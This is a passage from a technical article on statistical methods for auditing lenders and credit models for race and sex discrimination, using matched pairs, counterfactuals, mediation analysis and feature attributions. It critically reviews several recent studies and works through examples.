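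Unstable jobs are equally common in the two groups. The rates differ only when we compare people with equal debts, because a high debt is a sure sign of an unstable job for a white applicant but a weaker sign for a Black one. Matching on a feature that race has changed can therefore create a hidden difference between the groups, which statisticians call post-treatment bias.

### Simulated loans and real law students

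Alvarez and Ruggieri compared matching with structural counterfactuals on simulated loan applications, generated from equations they wrote. The data contain 5,000 applicants, including 1,712 women. Being a woman lowers salary by $15,000 on average. It also lowers the bank balance by $1,200 on average, on top of the reduction caused by the lower salary. The bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. The rule doesn't use gender, so gender can affect approval only indirectly, through salary and balance.

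They ran three tests for each woman:

- Matching is ordinary situation testing, with the 15 women and the 15 men nearest to her.
- The structural counterfactual flags her case if the bank refused her but would have approved the man she would have been.
- A hybrid, which they call counterfactual situation testing, compares the 15 women nearest to her with the 15 men nearest to her structural counterfactual.

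They repeated the tests on the law-student records that Kusner and colleagues had used, with an invented admission rule based on a weighted sum of college grades and entrance-test scores. The rule does not use race or gender, and it admits 505 people.

| Cases flagged, with 15 neighbours | Loans, gender | Law school, race | Law school, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the protected group | 1,712 | about 3,500 | about 9,500 |
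| Matching | 55 | 33 | 77 |
| Structural counterfactual | 376 | 231 | 56 |
| Hybrid | 288 | 256 | 78 |

The bank in the loan data ignores gender and treats two people with the same salary and balance identically, so matching should find no cases of discrimination. The 55 cases it does find must all come from inexact matches. In the averages that Alvarez and Ruggieri report, the women nearest to a flagged woman have a salary of $94,372 and a balance of $26,093, which puts them about $160 short of the bank's cutoff. The nearest men have more, at $96,182 and $26,347, which puts them about $2,900 over it.

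Closer matches were often impossible. The simulation's equations produce men's salaries only in multiples of $10,000, but women's salaries rarely fall on those values, so a woman on $94,000 has no exact counterpart. Matching also flagged 45 women as *favoured* over similar men, even though the simulation only ever penalises women. With 250 neighbours instead of 15, the number of women it flagged as victims rose from 55 to 204, because the larger groups contain worse matches.

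The 376 cases are women the bank refused because of the penalty built into their finances. The paper gives approval rates of 13.5% for women and 40% for men, which can't be right if the bank approved 53.5% of all applicants. These figures look like approved women and approved men as shares of all applicants, which would make the approval rates about 39% and 61%. On that reading, the bank refused about 1,040 women and would have approved 376 of them, or 36%, if they had been men.

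Alvarez and Ruggieri illustrate the method with a woman who earns $35,000 and has a balance of $7,948. Her structural counterfactual is a man who earns $50,796 and has a balance of $13,852. The bank's formula gives her a total of $74,740 and him a total of $120,056. Both totals are too low, so the bank refuses both applicants. She isn't one of the 376, because the large difference in finances that the equations attribute to her gender doesn't change the decision.

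The hybrid needs the same causal model as the structural counterfactual, so it doesn't help an auditor who has none. It flags fewer cases than the structural counterfactual because it compares only the neighbours. It can miss a woman whose male counterfactual would get a loan if the bank refused nearly all the men around him. When Alvarez and Ruggieri add the woman and her counterfactual to the two groups of neighbours, the hybrid flags 420 cases, including all 376 that the structural counterfactual flags.

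The other 44 are odd because the bank must have approved these women. According to the reported averages, it refused nobody in their test groups, which include the counterfactuals, so any woman it had refused would be among the 376. Alvarez and Ruggieri argue that such cases reveal a pattern of unfavourable decisions around borderline applicants. That may be true, but it's a stretch to call a woman a victim of individual discrimination when she got the loan. They also treat the hybrid's larger counts as an advantage, but larger counts are better only if the extra cases are real, which depends on whether indirect effects should count as discrimination.

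The gap between the methods also varies a great deal. Among the law students, the structural counterfactual flags seven times as many cases as matching does when the protected attribute is race, but fewer when it is gender. *Mutatis Mutandis*, a companion paper (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024), explains most of this difference. If the other features are independent of the protected attribute, the adjusted comparator and the matched one are the same. In the law-school equations, gender barely changes grades and test scores, so a woman's counterfactual has almost the same grades and scores as she does. The hybrid therefore searches among nearly the same men as matching does, and it flags 78 cases where matching flags 77. Race changes the scores much more, so the two methods search among different students.

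Results for non-white women support this explanation. When Alvarez and Ruggieri tested race and gender separately and required both tests to find discrimination, the hybrid flagged 8 women. When they treated "non-white woman" as a single attribute, it flagged 130. For the 122 additional women, the test for race found average refusal rates of 93% in the control group and 23% in the test group, while the test for gender found 96% and 94%. Matching flagged 5 women with the separate tests and 14 with the single attribute.

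The number of decisions a penalty changes also depends on where the cutoff falls. The bank's cutoff is near the middle of its applicants, so a moderate penalty changes many decisions. The law school admits 2.3% of its applicants, and most are so far below the cutoff that even a large penalty would not change their result.

### The racial gap in New York mortgage refusals

Rajamanickam tried to separate direct and indirect effects in real lending decisions, using the New York mortgage records. His finances are debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income and an estimated credit score. The calculation has three steps:

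1. Estimate how the chance of refusal depends on race, finances and the census tract.
2. For the direct effect, give everyone the finances typical of white applicants in the same kind of tract, and compare the predicted refusal rates with race set to Black and to white.
3. For the indirect effect, keep race set to Black and replace the finances typical of white applicants with those typical of Black applicants.

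He ran this on a sample of 30,000 applications, in which the gap in refusals was 7.9 percentage points, compared with 7.5 in the full data.

| | Percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect effect, through finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |

The indirect effect is about 77% of the gap. He attributes 2.4 points of it to debt-to-income ratio, 1.6 to credit score, 1.4 to income and 0.7 to loan-to-value ratio. The intervals are wide, and the direct effect could be anywhere from about 1% to 46% of the gap.

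The larger problem is in the proof. Rajamanickam says his method allows for hidden factors that affect both finances and decisions, such as neighbourhood disinvestment. But one step of the proof equates the refusal rate that a group would have if everyone in it were *given* certain finances with the refusal rate among members of the group who actually *have* those finances. These rates are equal only if the people who have those finances are like the rest of their group in every hidden way that affects decisions, which rules out the hidden factors he wants to allow.

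The unstable-jobs example satisfies all of his stated assumptions. His formula would estimate that being Black directly lowers the refusal rate by 17 points and raises it by 17 points through debt, although both effects are zero. Here the error makes direct discrimination look smaller and the role of finances look larger, but a different hidden factor could do the opposite.

He also describes the 1.9 points as a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. That proof requires the finances that Black applicants would have had if they were white to be systematically worse than those of the white reference group. Under his own assumptions, the two have the same distribution within each kind of tract, so the bound doesn't follow. (The correction terms in his printed estimator also have the wrong signs, though this may be a misprint that didn't affect the software.)

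The credit scores, which Rajamanickam estimated from interest rates and reasons for denial, add to the problem. If a lender charges a Black borrower with good credit a high interest rate, the method records a poor credit score. It does the same if the lender refuses a Black applicant out of prejudice and writes "credit history" on the form. In both cases, the method counts the lender's discrimination as a difference in finances. Rajamanickam expects errors in the scores to shrink the indirect effect, but errors like these would inflate it.

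He tests how easily a hidden factor could explain away the direct effect. The factor would have to be associated with both race and refusal by a risk ratio of at least 1.68, for example by making refusal 68% more likely. Something like savings or employment history could fairly easily meet that requirement. The same formula gives only about 1.1 for the lower end of the confidence interval.

The analysis supports a statistical finding that, in this sample, about a quarter of the racial gap remains after adjustment for the recorded finances, the estimated scores and the census tract. A matched comparison on the same variables would probably give a similar result. Rajamanickam equates the remaining gap with disparate treatment, but it could also come from a neutral rule that uses information missing from the records.

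### Whether race can vary on its own

All of this assumes that it makes sense to change a person's race and keep their finances fixed, which the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann disputes. As Álvarez and Ruggieri summarise the argument in *Mutatis Mutandis*, race is a social category, and comparing people who differ only in skin colour fails to capture how race affects the rest of their lives. On this view, a white man with a Black applicant's income, debts and neighbourhood isn't the same applicant with one fact changed, because living with the consequences of being Black is a large part of being Black, and the comparison removes it. Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu are also suspicious of any attempt to measure a causal effect of race.

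Álvarez and Ruggieri accept the criticism of matching but don't share the suspicion of causal models. They imagine a university that grants tenure purely on the number of publications. It refuses Clara, a mother with 12 papers. It also refused Mike, who has 12 papers, so comparing her with him shows no discrimination. But motherhood takes time away from research, and if it reduced her output by about six papers, the right comparison may be with Vincent, who has 18 and got tenure. They argue that choosing either man means taking a view about what makes two people similar, though they don't claim that Vincent is always the better choice.

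Someone still has to supply the figure of six papers, and that requires the causal model that auditors lack. It is also unclear how far back to go because, as Gaebler and colleagues observe, there is no clear moment when race is "assigned" to a person. Even birth is too late, since a child's circumstances depend partly on the parents' race.

Gaebler and colleagues avoid the problem by asking a narrower question, about *perceived* race. A lender acts on a file and on an impression of the applicant's race, not on everything that race has done to the applicant. In principle, an experimenter could change that impression by altering, say, the name on the file. The applicant's income and debts are already fixed when the lender forms the impression, so the premise that the attribute does not change them holds for perceived race.

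Let Z be the applicant's race as the lender perceives it, X the rest of the file, and D(z) the decision that the lender would make on the file if it perceived race z. For people who have applied, the quantity of interest is

$$E[D(\text{Black})-D(\text{white})\mid \text{applied}]$$

An auditor can estimate it from ordinary records under overlap and a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability:

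$$D(z)\perp Z\mid X,\ \text{applied}$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Among applicants with identical files, perceived race must be unrelated to how the lender would treat the file under either perception. The condition fails if the lender also uses something missing from X that is more common in one group. If it holds, the auditor can estimate the effect of perceived race on the lender's treatment by exact matching, which means comparing Black and white applicants with the same file and averaging the differences over all files. The word "subset" means that the analysis covers only people who applied. Discrimination at earlier stages, such as in hiring or schooling, doesn't bias the estimate, but the estimate doesn't include it.

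Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black arrestees and 50% of the white ones. After adjustment for criminal history, alleged offences and other facts, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black arrestees, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to 0.2. The data lacked some evidence that prosecutors used, such as forensic results. A missing factor as informative as everything on record except the alleged offences could move the estimate above 13 points. They consider such a factor extreme and conclude that perceived race has a limited effect on charging in this county.

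Even if race had no effect on charging decisions, those decisions could still be open to other objections. Prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly the same rate in the 1,637 cases where police alleged drug possession, but 62% of the 748 people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents. Gaebler and colleagues write that if prosecuting drug possession doesn't serve the community, these decisions have an unjustified disparate impact, however evenly prosecutors make them.

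In lending, an applicant's financial data aren't always final before the lender perceives race. In the examiners' example of overtime pay, the lender calculates the debt-to-income ratio after meeting the applicant, so the ratio may be an effect of perceived race. Perceived race may also affect credit reports if a loan officer helps only some applicants correct them. Gaebler and colleagues warn that later stages are hard to isolate when one person makes every decision in a sequence. An auditor can reduce the problem by using facts that the lender didn't influence, such as gross pay reported by the employer and a credit bureau's score.

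### Which question each comparison answers

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different audits.

| The auditor's question | Suitable comparison | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Does the lender treat similar files differently by race? | Applicants matched on everything the lender used | A complete file that the lender's own treatment has not altered |
| Would this woman have got the loan if she had been a man, with everything that follows from that? | Her structural counterfactual | A causal model of her finances |
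| How much of a group's disadvantage passes through its finances? | Separate estimates of direct and indirect effects | No hidden common cause of finances and decisions |
| Should the lender rely on these finances at all? | None | An argument about which inequalities a lender has to answer for |

Kohler-Hausmann's objection is strongest when an auditor finds no gap within pairs and declares the lender fair to Black applicants in general. It is weaker when an examiner wants to know whether a particular loan officer waived the debt limit only for white applicants, because the examiner then needs to consider only the officer's perception of race.

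Popoola and Sheppard's method is closest to the first row of the table, but it matches on F and the label instead of the complete file, so a gap within their pairs need not come from race itself. An auditor of a scoring model can at least find the source of the gap by scoring as many altered records as needed.

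## Comparing a model's predictions across matched pairs

A scoring model may give a woman and her matched counterpart different scores. An auditor who can query the model can then score records that combine values from both people to see which differences affect the score.

The refused woman in the earlier example earns $60,000, and her closest match was Ben. Suppose she lives in the north of the city, he lives in the south, and the lender uses this invented model:

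$$\text{score}=500+2\,\text{income}-\text{DTI}-\text{LTV}-15\,\text{north}-5A$$

Income is in thousands of dollars, DTI and LTV are the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios in percent, and "north" is 1 for people who live there. She scores 484 and Ben scores 514. Because the model is linear, each difference between them contributes its size times its weight:

| Source of the gap | Her value minus Ben's | Weight | Points |
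|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Side of the city | 1 | −15 | −15 |
| Income | −10 | 2 | −20 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −5 | −1 | +5 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | −5 | −1 | +5 |

The gap of 30 points therefore has three parts: 5 points from the protected attribute, 15 from a feature outside F, and 10 from financial differences that the matching failed to remove. With R for the inputs that are neither in F nor the attribute itself, and a tilde for the counterpart, the general form for a linear model is

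$$f(x)-f(\tilde{x})=w_A(A-\tilde{A})+w_R\cdot(R-\tilde{R})+w_F\cdot(F-\tilde{F})$$

The 5-point penalty for sex violates Regulation B on its face. Whether the 15-point penalty for living in the north is acceptable depends on why the lender uses the address. The 10 points for finances are an error in the audit, and this kind of error can raise or lower the measured gap. If Ben earned $50,000 instead of $70,000, he would score 474, and the woman would score 10 points higher than him even though the model penalises her for both her sex and her address.

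For a non-linear model, the auditor can start from the woman's record and swap in Ben's values one group of features at a time, but the order may affect how much each group contributes. Suppose the penalty for living in the north applies only to people who earn less than $65,000. If the auditor changes her address first, the address accounts for 15 points and her finances for 10. If the auditor changes her finances first, her income rises to $70,000, the penalty disappears, and finances account for all 25. The auditor can average over the possible orders, which gives 7.5 points to the address and 17.5 to finances. The auditor can also use integrated gradients, the method Popoola and Sheppard use for explanations. It moves from one record to the other in a straight line and adds up each feature's effect along the way. With Ben's record as the starting point, the contributions sum to the gap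 in scores.

All of these methods score people who don't exist, such as a woman with her own address and Ben's finances. Popoola and Sheppard object to flipping the attribute for the same reason, though the problem is milder here when the two records are close.

### Models that do not see the protected attribute

Most lenders' models don't take race or sex as an input, so the term for A disappears. Write such a model as f(F, R), and assume it is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same score. Two people with the same F and the same R must then get the same score, whatever their group. If they differ, the gap splits exactly into two parts:

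$$f(F,R)-f(\tilde{F},\tilde{R})=\big[f(F,R)-f(F,\tilde{R})\big]+\big[f(F,\tilde{R})-f(\tilde{F},\tilde{R})\big]$$

In the first bracket, finances stay fixed and everything outside F changes, while in the second, only the finances change. So any gap comes from features outside F, imperfect matching, or both. If the model uses nothing outside F, the gap comes entirely from imperfect matching.

This makes it easy for a blind model to pass. In the two-sided city, an auditor who matches on every input will find no gap between exact matches, even if the model refuses everyone in the north.

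A significance test can't correct for a bad match. Of the 55 false alarms that ordinary matching raised in Alvarez and Ruggieri's simulated loans, 44 were statistically significant. With 250 neighbours instead of 15, 148 of 204 false alarms were significant. The test can rule out chance, but these gaps came from real financial differences between the applicants.

### How much an inexact match can explain

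An auditor who has only the scores, and can't query the model, can still limit the part of the gap that comes from match distance. The reasoning is the same as for choosing a threshold from the model's score. If L is the most that the score can change per standard deviation of movement on F, and d is the match distance, then

$$|f(F,R)-f(\tilde{F},R)|\le L\,d\le L\,\delta$$

In the invented model, a difference of one standard deviation in income ($20,000) changes the prediction by 40 points, and one standard deviation in either ratio changes it by 10. L is the length of the vector of these slopes, √(40² + 10² + 10²), or 42.4. Ben is at a distance of 0.87 from his match, so the differences in their finances could explain up to 37 points of the gap between their predictions. They explain only 10 because the limit assumes that he differs in the direction that changes the prediction most, whereas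 his higher debts partly offset his higher income.

If the gap had been 60 points, at least 23 of them would have come from sex or the side of the city. With a gap of 30, the limit does not show that any of the points came from either. To keep the financial part below 5 points in every pair, the auditor would need a δ of about 0.12, which would leave very few pairs if F had six features.

The limit works for scores but not for decisions, because a decision jumps from refusal to approval at the cutoff and so has no finite L. For a logistic regression that outputs a probability, L is at most a quarter of the L for the log-odds, since the probability curve's steepest slope, at 50%, is one quarter. For a neural network, an auditor can calculate a safe L from the weights of each layer, but it is usually much larger than the real slope. An auditor who can query the model should skip the limit and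 score the woman with Ben's finances.

### Mortgage models with and without race

Ghoba and Colaner published an early test of predictions within matched pairs. In their 2019 HMDA data, lenders approved 89.8% of white applications and 76.7% of Black ones. After matching the two groups by brackets, they held back a quarter of the pairs, about 85,000, for testing. They trained models to predict approval and interest rates in four ways:

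1. Use every feature, including race, and the unmatched data.
2. Leave out race.
3. Leave out race and train only on matched pairs.
4. Do the same, but first swap the labels of the two people in each training pair with a probability of one half.

They measured unfairness as the mean absolute difference between the predictions for the Black and the white member of each test pair:

$$\text{CFU}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{y}_i(b)-\hat{y}_i(w)\right|$$

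A value of 0.05 means that the predicted chances of approval differ by five percentage points in the average pair. Their results for approvals were:

| Training | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.0771 | 0.0366 |
| No race | 0.0224 | 0.0042 |
| No race, matched pairs | 0.0236 | 0.0074 |
| No race, matched pairs, swapped labels | 0.0249 | 0.0063 |

Leaving out race cut the difference by 71% for the neural network and 89% for the random forest. It didn't reduce accuracy, and the network's AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.771. Training on matched pairs didn't reduce the difference any further, and neither did swapping labels for the network. Ghoba and Colaner conclude that removing bias from the data, even by matching, does not make a model perfectly fair.

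Their remaining differences can't support that conclusion. Without race, the models had seven inputs, and the matching covered all of them. Sex, state, loan type and type of lien were the same within each pair. Income, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio fell in the same brackets but could differ inside them. The whole 0.0224 must therefore come from differences inside the brackets, or from values that were missing for one member of a pair. To get zero, a model would have to treat an income of $55,000 the same as one of $105,000, which would make it a worse credit model without any clear gain in fairness.

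Training on matched pairs was unlikely to fix this, because it doesn't bring the members of the test pairs closer together. Swapping labels might have helped a little by accident. If a pair's members are random picks from the same bracket, swapping half of the labels halves the relationship between income and approval inside that bracket, so a model has less to learn from it. The results for interest rates fit this explanation better than those for approvals. A random forest's average difference was 0.0317 percentage points with race, 0.0316 without it, 0.0297 with matched pairs and 0.0217 with swapped labels. Leaving out race barely changed the forest's average difference, but it reduced a linear regression's from 0.1124 to 0.0244.

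Ghoba and Colaner consider the remaining gaps in interest rates negligible, since lenders usually set rates in steps of more than 0.1 points. They don't report repeated training runs, so small changes such as the one from 0.0224 to 0.0249 may also reflect the network's random starting point.

### Absolute and signed differences

Suppose a model scores the Black applicant two points higher than their match in one pair and two points lower in the next. The mean absolute difference is two points, and the mean signed difference is zero. Small matching errors therefore increase the absolute measure but cancel out in the signed one if they are equally common in both directions. Collecting more pairs, even a million, would only make the estimate of the same two-point absolute difference more precise.

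An absolute measure also responds weakly to a real disadvantage. The network's mean absolute difference is 0.0224, so if the signed differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 0.028. If every Black applicant's predicted chance of approval then fell by one percentage point, the mean absolute difference would rise only from 0.0224 to 0.0238. The mean signed difference would move from zero to 0.01, which would be easy to detect because its standard error with 85,000 pairs is about 0.0001.

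The US housing department, HUD, has had to choose between similar measures for decades. Its researchers use situation testing in its original form, sending pairs of testers of different races to housing agents. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the agent favoured the white tester. The net measure subtracts from this the share in which the agent favoured the minority tester. In the 2012 study, which ran 8,047 tests, researchers put more weight on the net measure because gross measures "reflect a lot of random differences in treatment", as HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) explains. For example, an agent may have rented out the flat between the two visits.

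Cancelling can also hide real differences. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* points out that the net measure is too small if agents systematically steer white home seekers away from some units. Similarly, a model that marks down Black applicants in one city and favours them in another could show a signed difference of zero. An auditor needs a measure that doesn't let real differences cancel, and a way to tell how large that measure would be if group membership didn't matter.

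### Pairs from the same group

In a within-group control match, the auditor finds the nearest white applicant and the nearest *other Black* applicant for each Black applicant, using the same features, label rule and threshold. The two Black applicants are the same race, so the difference in their scores shows how large a difference imperfect matching produces by itself. The auditor then checks whether score differences are larger between groups than within them.

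As a control, Ghoba and Colaner could have paired each Black applicant in their test set with another Black applicant from the same brackets, but they don't report doing so. If the network's average difference for those pairs were also about 0.022, ordinary variation inside the brackets would explain their result. If it were 0.010, the cross-racial pairs would be less alike financially than the pairs of Black applicants, probably because white applicants have higher incomes within a bracket.

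HUD tried the idea with people in 2000. In two metropolitan areas, it sent three testers to ask about each advertised home, two of them of the same race. HUD's *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* gives preliminary results, with only about 70 tests behind each figure:

| Black–white tests | White tester favoured | Same-race difference | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home sales: agent offers help with financing | 30.0% | 20.7% | 9.3 points |
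| Rentals: agent says the advertised unit is available | 8.5% | 12.7% | −4.2 points |

For financing, random variation accounts for about two thirds of the apparent favouritism, and the rest is statistically significant. For rentals, two testers of the same race got different answers more often than the white tester in a mixed-race pair got the better answer. HUD suggests that agents may take extra care to be consistent when customers of different races visit in quick succession. If so, same-race pairs would overstate the randomness in mixed-race pairs.

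A control made from loan records has a different weakness because the groups differ in size. In the New York mortgage sample, a Black applicant has about twelve times as many potential white matches as Black ones. If both groups had the same spread of finances and F had six features, the closest Black match would be about 50% farther away than the closest white match. The control would then exaggerate the effect of poor matching and could hide a real disparity. An auditor can randomly thin out the larger pool or choose controls with about the same match distances as the pairs they check.

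Cross-group pairs can be the same distance apart as same-group control pairs and still differ in a consistent direction. If white counterparts are usually a little richer, while same-group controls are richer or poorer at random, the difference in predictions between groups will exceed the control difference even when race plays no role. The auditor should check the balance of each feature in both sets of pairs. If the model doesn't use race, any difference beyond the control must still come from features outside F or from a systematic difference in finances.

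The clearest recent uses of such controls are in language-model audits that change only the name on a document. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), an audit of hiring tools, replaces a white woman's name with a Black woman's and, as a baseline, with another white woman's. It also swaps random characters and removes line breaks to test whether a tool is unstable in general. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) tests search models on 120 pairs of names, including some pairs from the same group. Because the documents differ only in the name, these controls measure sensitivity to names, not the quality of a match between two real people.

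A language model may give the same file different scores, so when a lender uses one, the auditor should also score each file several times. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on medical decisions, uses the term "floor" for the rate at which decisions change when the input stays the same, and finds that estimating it takes a fair number of cases. The estimate was 13.6% with four cases and 8.7% with sixteen, and the lower figure raised the number of cases needed for a planned comparison from 184 to 289. The paper also warns against switching off the model's randomness for the audit if the deployed system leaves it on, because the auditor would then be testing a different decision rule.

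A control must also use the same number of people as the comparison it checks. The highest and lowest of six random numbers are farther apart on average than two random numbers, by a factor of 2.25 if the numbers follow a bell curve. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, had language models make hiring, lending and medical decisions about invented people whose names suggested one of six combinations of race and gender. In an early draft, they compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six scores with the difference between two runs on the same file. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this for substantial disparity, though nearly all of it came from comparing six scores with two. An auditor who compares a Black applicant with counterparts from five other groups and reports the widest gap therefore needs a control with six people.

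### Peers for small firms

In *Peer-induced Fairness*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2024) propose another test for credit approval, in which each applicant has many counterparts instead of one. They apply it to 4,159 records from a British survey of small and medium-sized businesses between 2012 and 2020. They use firm size in place of the protected attribute, although discrimination law doesn't protect small firms and a lender may have good reasons to consider size. They compare 1,719 micro-firms (fewer than ten employees and a turnover below £2 million) with 2,440 larger firms.

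Their way of choosing peers looks like propensity-score matching but works quite differently. Let e(x) be the probability that a firm with features x is a micro-firm, and p the overall share of micro-firms, which is 41%. Each firm gets an "identification coefficient":

$$\xi=\frac{e(x)}{p}\ \text{for a micro-firm},\qquad \xi=\frac{1-e(x)}{1-p}\ \text{for a larger firm}$$

A larger firm is a peer if its coefficient is within δ of the micro-firm's, where δ is 0.3 standard deviations of the micro-firms' coefficients. The coefficient measures how typical a firm is of its own group. A micro-firm whose features give it a 60% chance of being a micro-firm has a coefficient of 1.45. A larger firm with the same features has a coefficient of 0.68, so it isn't a peer. To reach 1.45, a larger firm needs features that give it only a 15% chance of being a micro-firm.

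The method therefore compares typical small firms with typical large ones. Fang and colleagues want to allow for the effect of size on a firm's other features, which ordinary matching ignores, so their peers are closer in aim to structural counterfactuals. But the coefficient doesn't show what a particular firm would look like if it were larger, because two firms can be equally typical of their group and have very different risk ratings and profits. In proving that their rule finds valid peers, Fang and colleagues also treat two probabilities as equal because both are very small, but that reasoning would make almost any two firms peers.

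Their test for each micro-firm has four steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression to the banks' recorded decisions and use it to predict every firm's chance of approval.
2. Find the micro-firm's peers, and set the firm aside if it has too few (they want more than 35).
3. Draw 30 peers at random and average their predicted chances. Do this 100 times.
4. Use a z-test to check whether the mean of the 100 averages equals the micro-firm's own predicted chance.

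They find that the model treats 2.48% of micro-firms fairly, discriminates against 41.51% and favours 56.40%. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because they come from separate tests.) They call this evidence of "a serious and inequitable banking environment".

The test would give almost the same result if size didn't matter at all, because it checks whether a firm is exactly average, and hardly any firm is. Let σ be the standard deviation of the peers' predicted chances. An average of 30 peers has a standard error of σ/√30, and the mean of 100 such averages has one of σ/√3000, or about 0.018σ. By the usual 5% standard, a micro-firm counts as fairly treated only if its predicted chance is within 0.036σ of the mean. A firm drawn at random from the same normal distribution as its peers would have a 2.9% probability of landing that close.

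Drawing 1,000 samples instead of 100 would shrink the share of "fairly treated" firms further without adding any information about firms. A within-group control would have exposed the problem, because the same test would also label nearly all micro-firms as mistreated or favoured when comparing each with similar micro-firms.

Fang and colleagues offer two checks on their results. First, banks had refused 52.42% of the micro-firms that suffered the most severe discrimination by their measure, but only 9.97% of those firms' peers. We would expect such a gap from any regression that predicts refusals reasonably well, because firms are placed in the severe category for having a low predicted chance of approval. Second, they reduced the share of micro-firms in the data from 41% to as little as 11%, and about 95% of the outcomes stayed the same. This shows that the procedure is stable but not that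 its labels are correct, since a test that labels nearly everyone as unfairly treated would also be stable.

### Auditing a model and auditing past decisions

The regression in that study is the researchers' own summary of banks' decisions about surveyed firms, not any bank's model. Ghoba and Colaner likewise trained their own models on lenders' recorded decisions. Such results can show how a method works, but they are weak evidence about a lender, because a model and the people whose decisions it learned from need different audits.

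An auditor who has the lender's model can change one input and score the file again, and only information the model received can affect its score. A loan officer decides each application once and may rely on unrecorded information. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that a rejected woman can't apply to the same bank repeatedly, so the auditor has to look at decisions about many similar applicants instead.

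Ghoba and Colaner also compare the lenders' actual decisions within their matched pairs. They find that lenders still approved white applicants more often and attribute the gap to race alone. But the lenders could see credit scores, which the public HMDA data lack, so some of that gap may come from differences in credit history. Ghoba and Colaner trained their models without credit scores, so credit history can't directly explain a difference between a model's predictions for two matched applicants.

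The missing credit score can still affect what a model learns. If Black applicants had lower credit scores than white applicants with the same recorded finances, a model trained with race as an input would use race as a stand-in for the score. Part of the 0.0771 may come from this. The lenders' own models, which had the credit score, might not have needed race. A model trained without race can't show what the loan officers did either, because it would give the same prediction to any two people with identical records even if the officers had refused one in ten qualified Black applicants out of prejudice.

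## Comparing a model's explanations across matched pairs

Two applicants can receive the same decision for different reasons. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of a lender who judges men mainly on credit scores and women mainly on employment history. This lender could approve men and women at equal rates and still hold them to different standards, and comparing its decisions would not reveal that. Popoola and Sheppard therefore also compare how a model arrives at its predictions for the two members of a matched pair.

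A neural network outputs a score without an explanation, so the researchers use integrated gradients, a feature attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It divides the model's score for a person among the features on that person's record.

### Integrated gradients

The method explains why an applicant's score differs from that of a reference record, the baseline:

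1. Start at the baseline b, which might be the average refused woman.
2. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant x. Popoola and Sheppard take 32 steps.
3. At each step, measure the model's slope for each feature, meaning how much the score would change per unit of that feature.
4. Average each feature's slopes along the line, and multiply by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's.

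For feature j of a model f, this gives

$$\text{IG}_j(x;b)=\bar g_j\,(x_j-b_j),\qquad \bar g_j=\int_0^1 \partial_j f\big((1-t)\,b+t\,x\big)\,dt$$

where ∂ⱼf is the slope for feature j, t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant, and ḡⱼ is the average slope along the line.

The attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness. In a linear model the slopes are constant, so each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's.

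In the invented linear model from the previous section, the refused woman scored 484 and Ben scored 514. Suppose the average refused woman earns $50,000, with a debt-to-income ratio of 40% and a loan-to-value ratio of 85%, and 60% of refused women live in the north. This baseline scores 461.

| Feature | The woman's attribution | Ben's attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +20 | +40 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | +4 | −1 |
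| Loan-to-value ratio | +5 | 0 |
| Side of the city | −6 | +9 |
| Sex | 0 | +5 |
| Total | +23 | +53 |

Her sex contributes nothing because the baseline is also a woman, while Ben gains 5 points for being a man. Subtracting his column from hers gives the same breakdown of the 30-point gap as before, including the 5 points for sex and the 15 for living in the north.

With a neural network, the result also depends on the records along the straight line between the baseline and the applicant. Some of these records describe people who can't exist, such as someone who lives 60% in the north. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that they rely on the line crossing a meaningful region. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms single out the straight-line method, but each "fixes the attribution class and the path in advance".

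### One baseline for both people

It might seem natural to compare each person with the average of their own group, but Popoola and Sheppard show why this is a mistake. In their example, one applicant earns $60,000 and belongs to a group that averages $50,000. The counterpart earns $62,000 and belongs to a group that averages $55,000. Even if the model weighs income identically for everyone, the income attributions are in the ratio of 10 to 7, so the person with the lower income gets more credit for it. If both use the first group's average, the attributions are in the ratio of 10 to 12, and the difference of 2 is the real difference in income. (They attribute the earlier difference of 3 entirely to the baselines. More exactly, the baselines add 5 and the real difference in income takes away 2.)

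Under their rule, both explanations use the average record of people who share the first applicant's group and label. An audit of the woman therefore uses the average record of refused women. An audit of Ben, with her as his counterpart, would use the average record of refused men, so it could produce a different result for the same two people.

This reasoning undermines the method in Popoola and Sheppard's March paper, which explains one applicant's score twice, once against each group's average, and penalises the difference. Because the applicant stays the same, the difference for each feature in a linear model is the feature's weight times the gap between the group averages. The method therefore penalises a model for using income whenever the groups' average incomes differ. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey from the same month as the matching paper,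 Popoola and Sheppard (2026) still describe the method as catching reliance on features "without legitimate predictive justification".

### The consistency score

To compare two explanations, Popoola and Sheppard treat each one as an arrow with one coordinate per feature. They scale both arrows to length 1, measure the distance between their tips and halve it. With u for the applicant's attributions and ũ for the counterpart's, the score for a pair is

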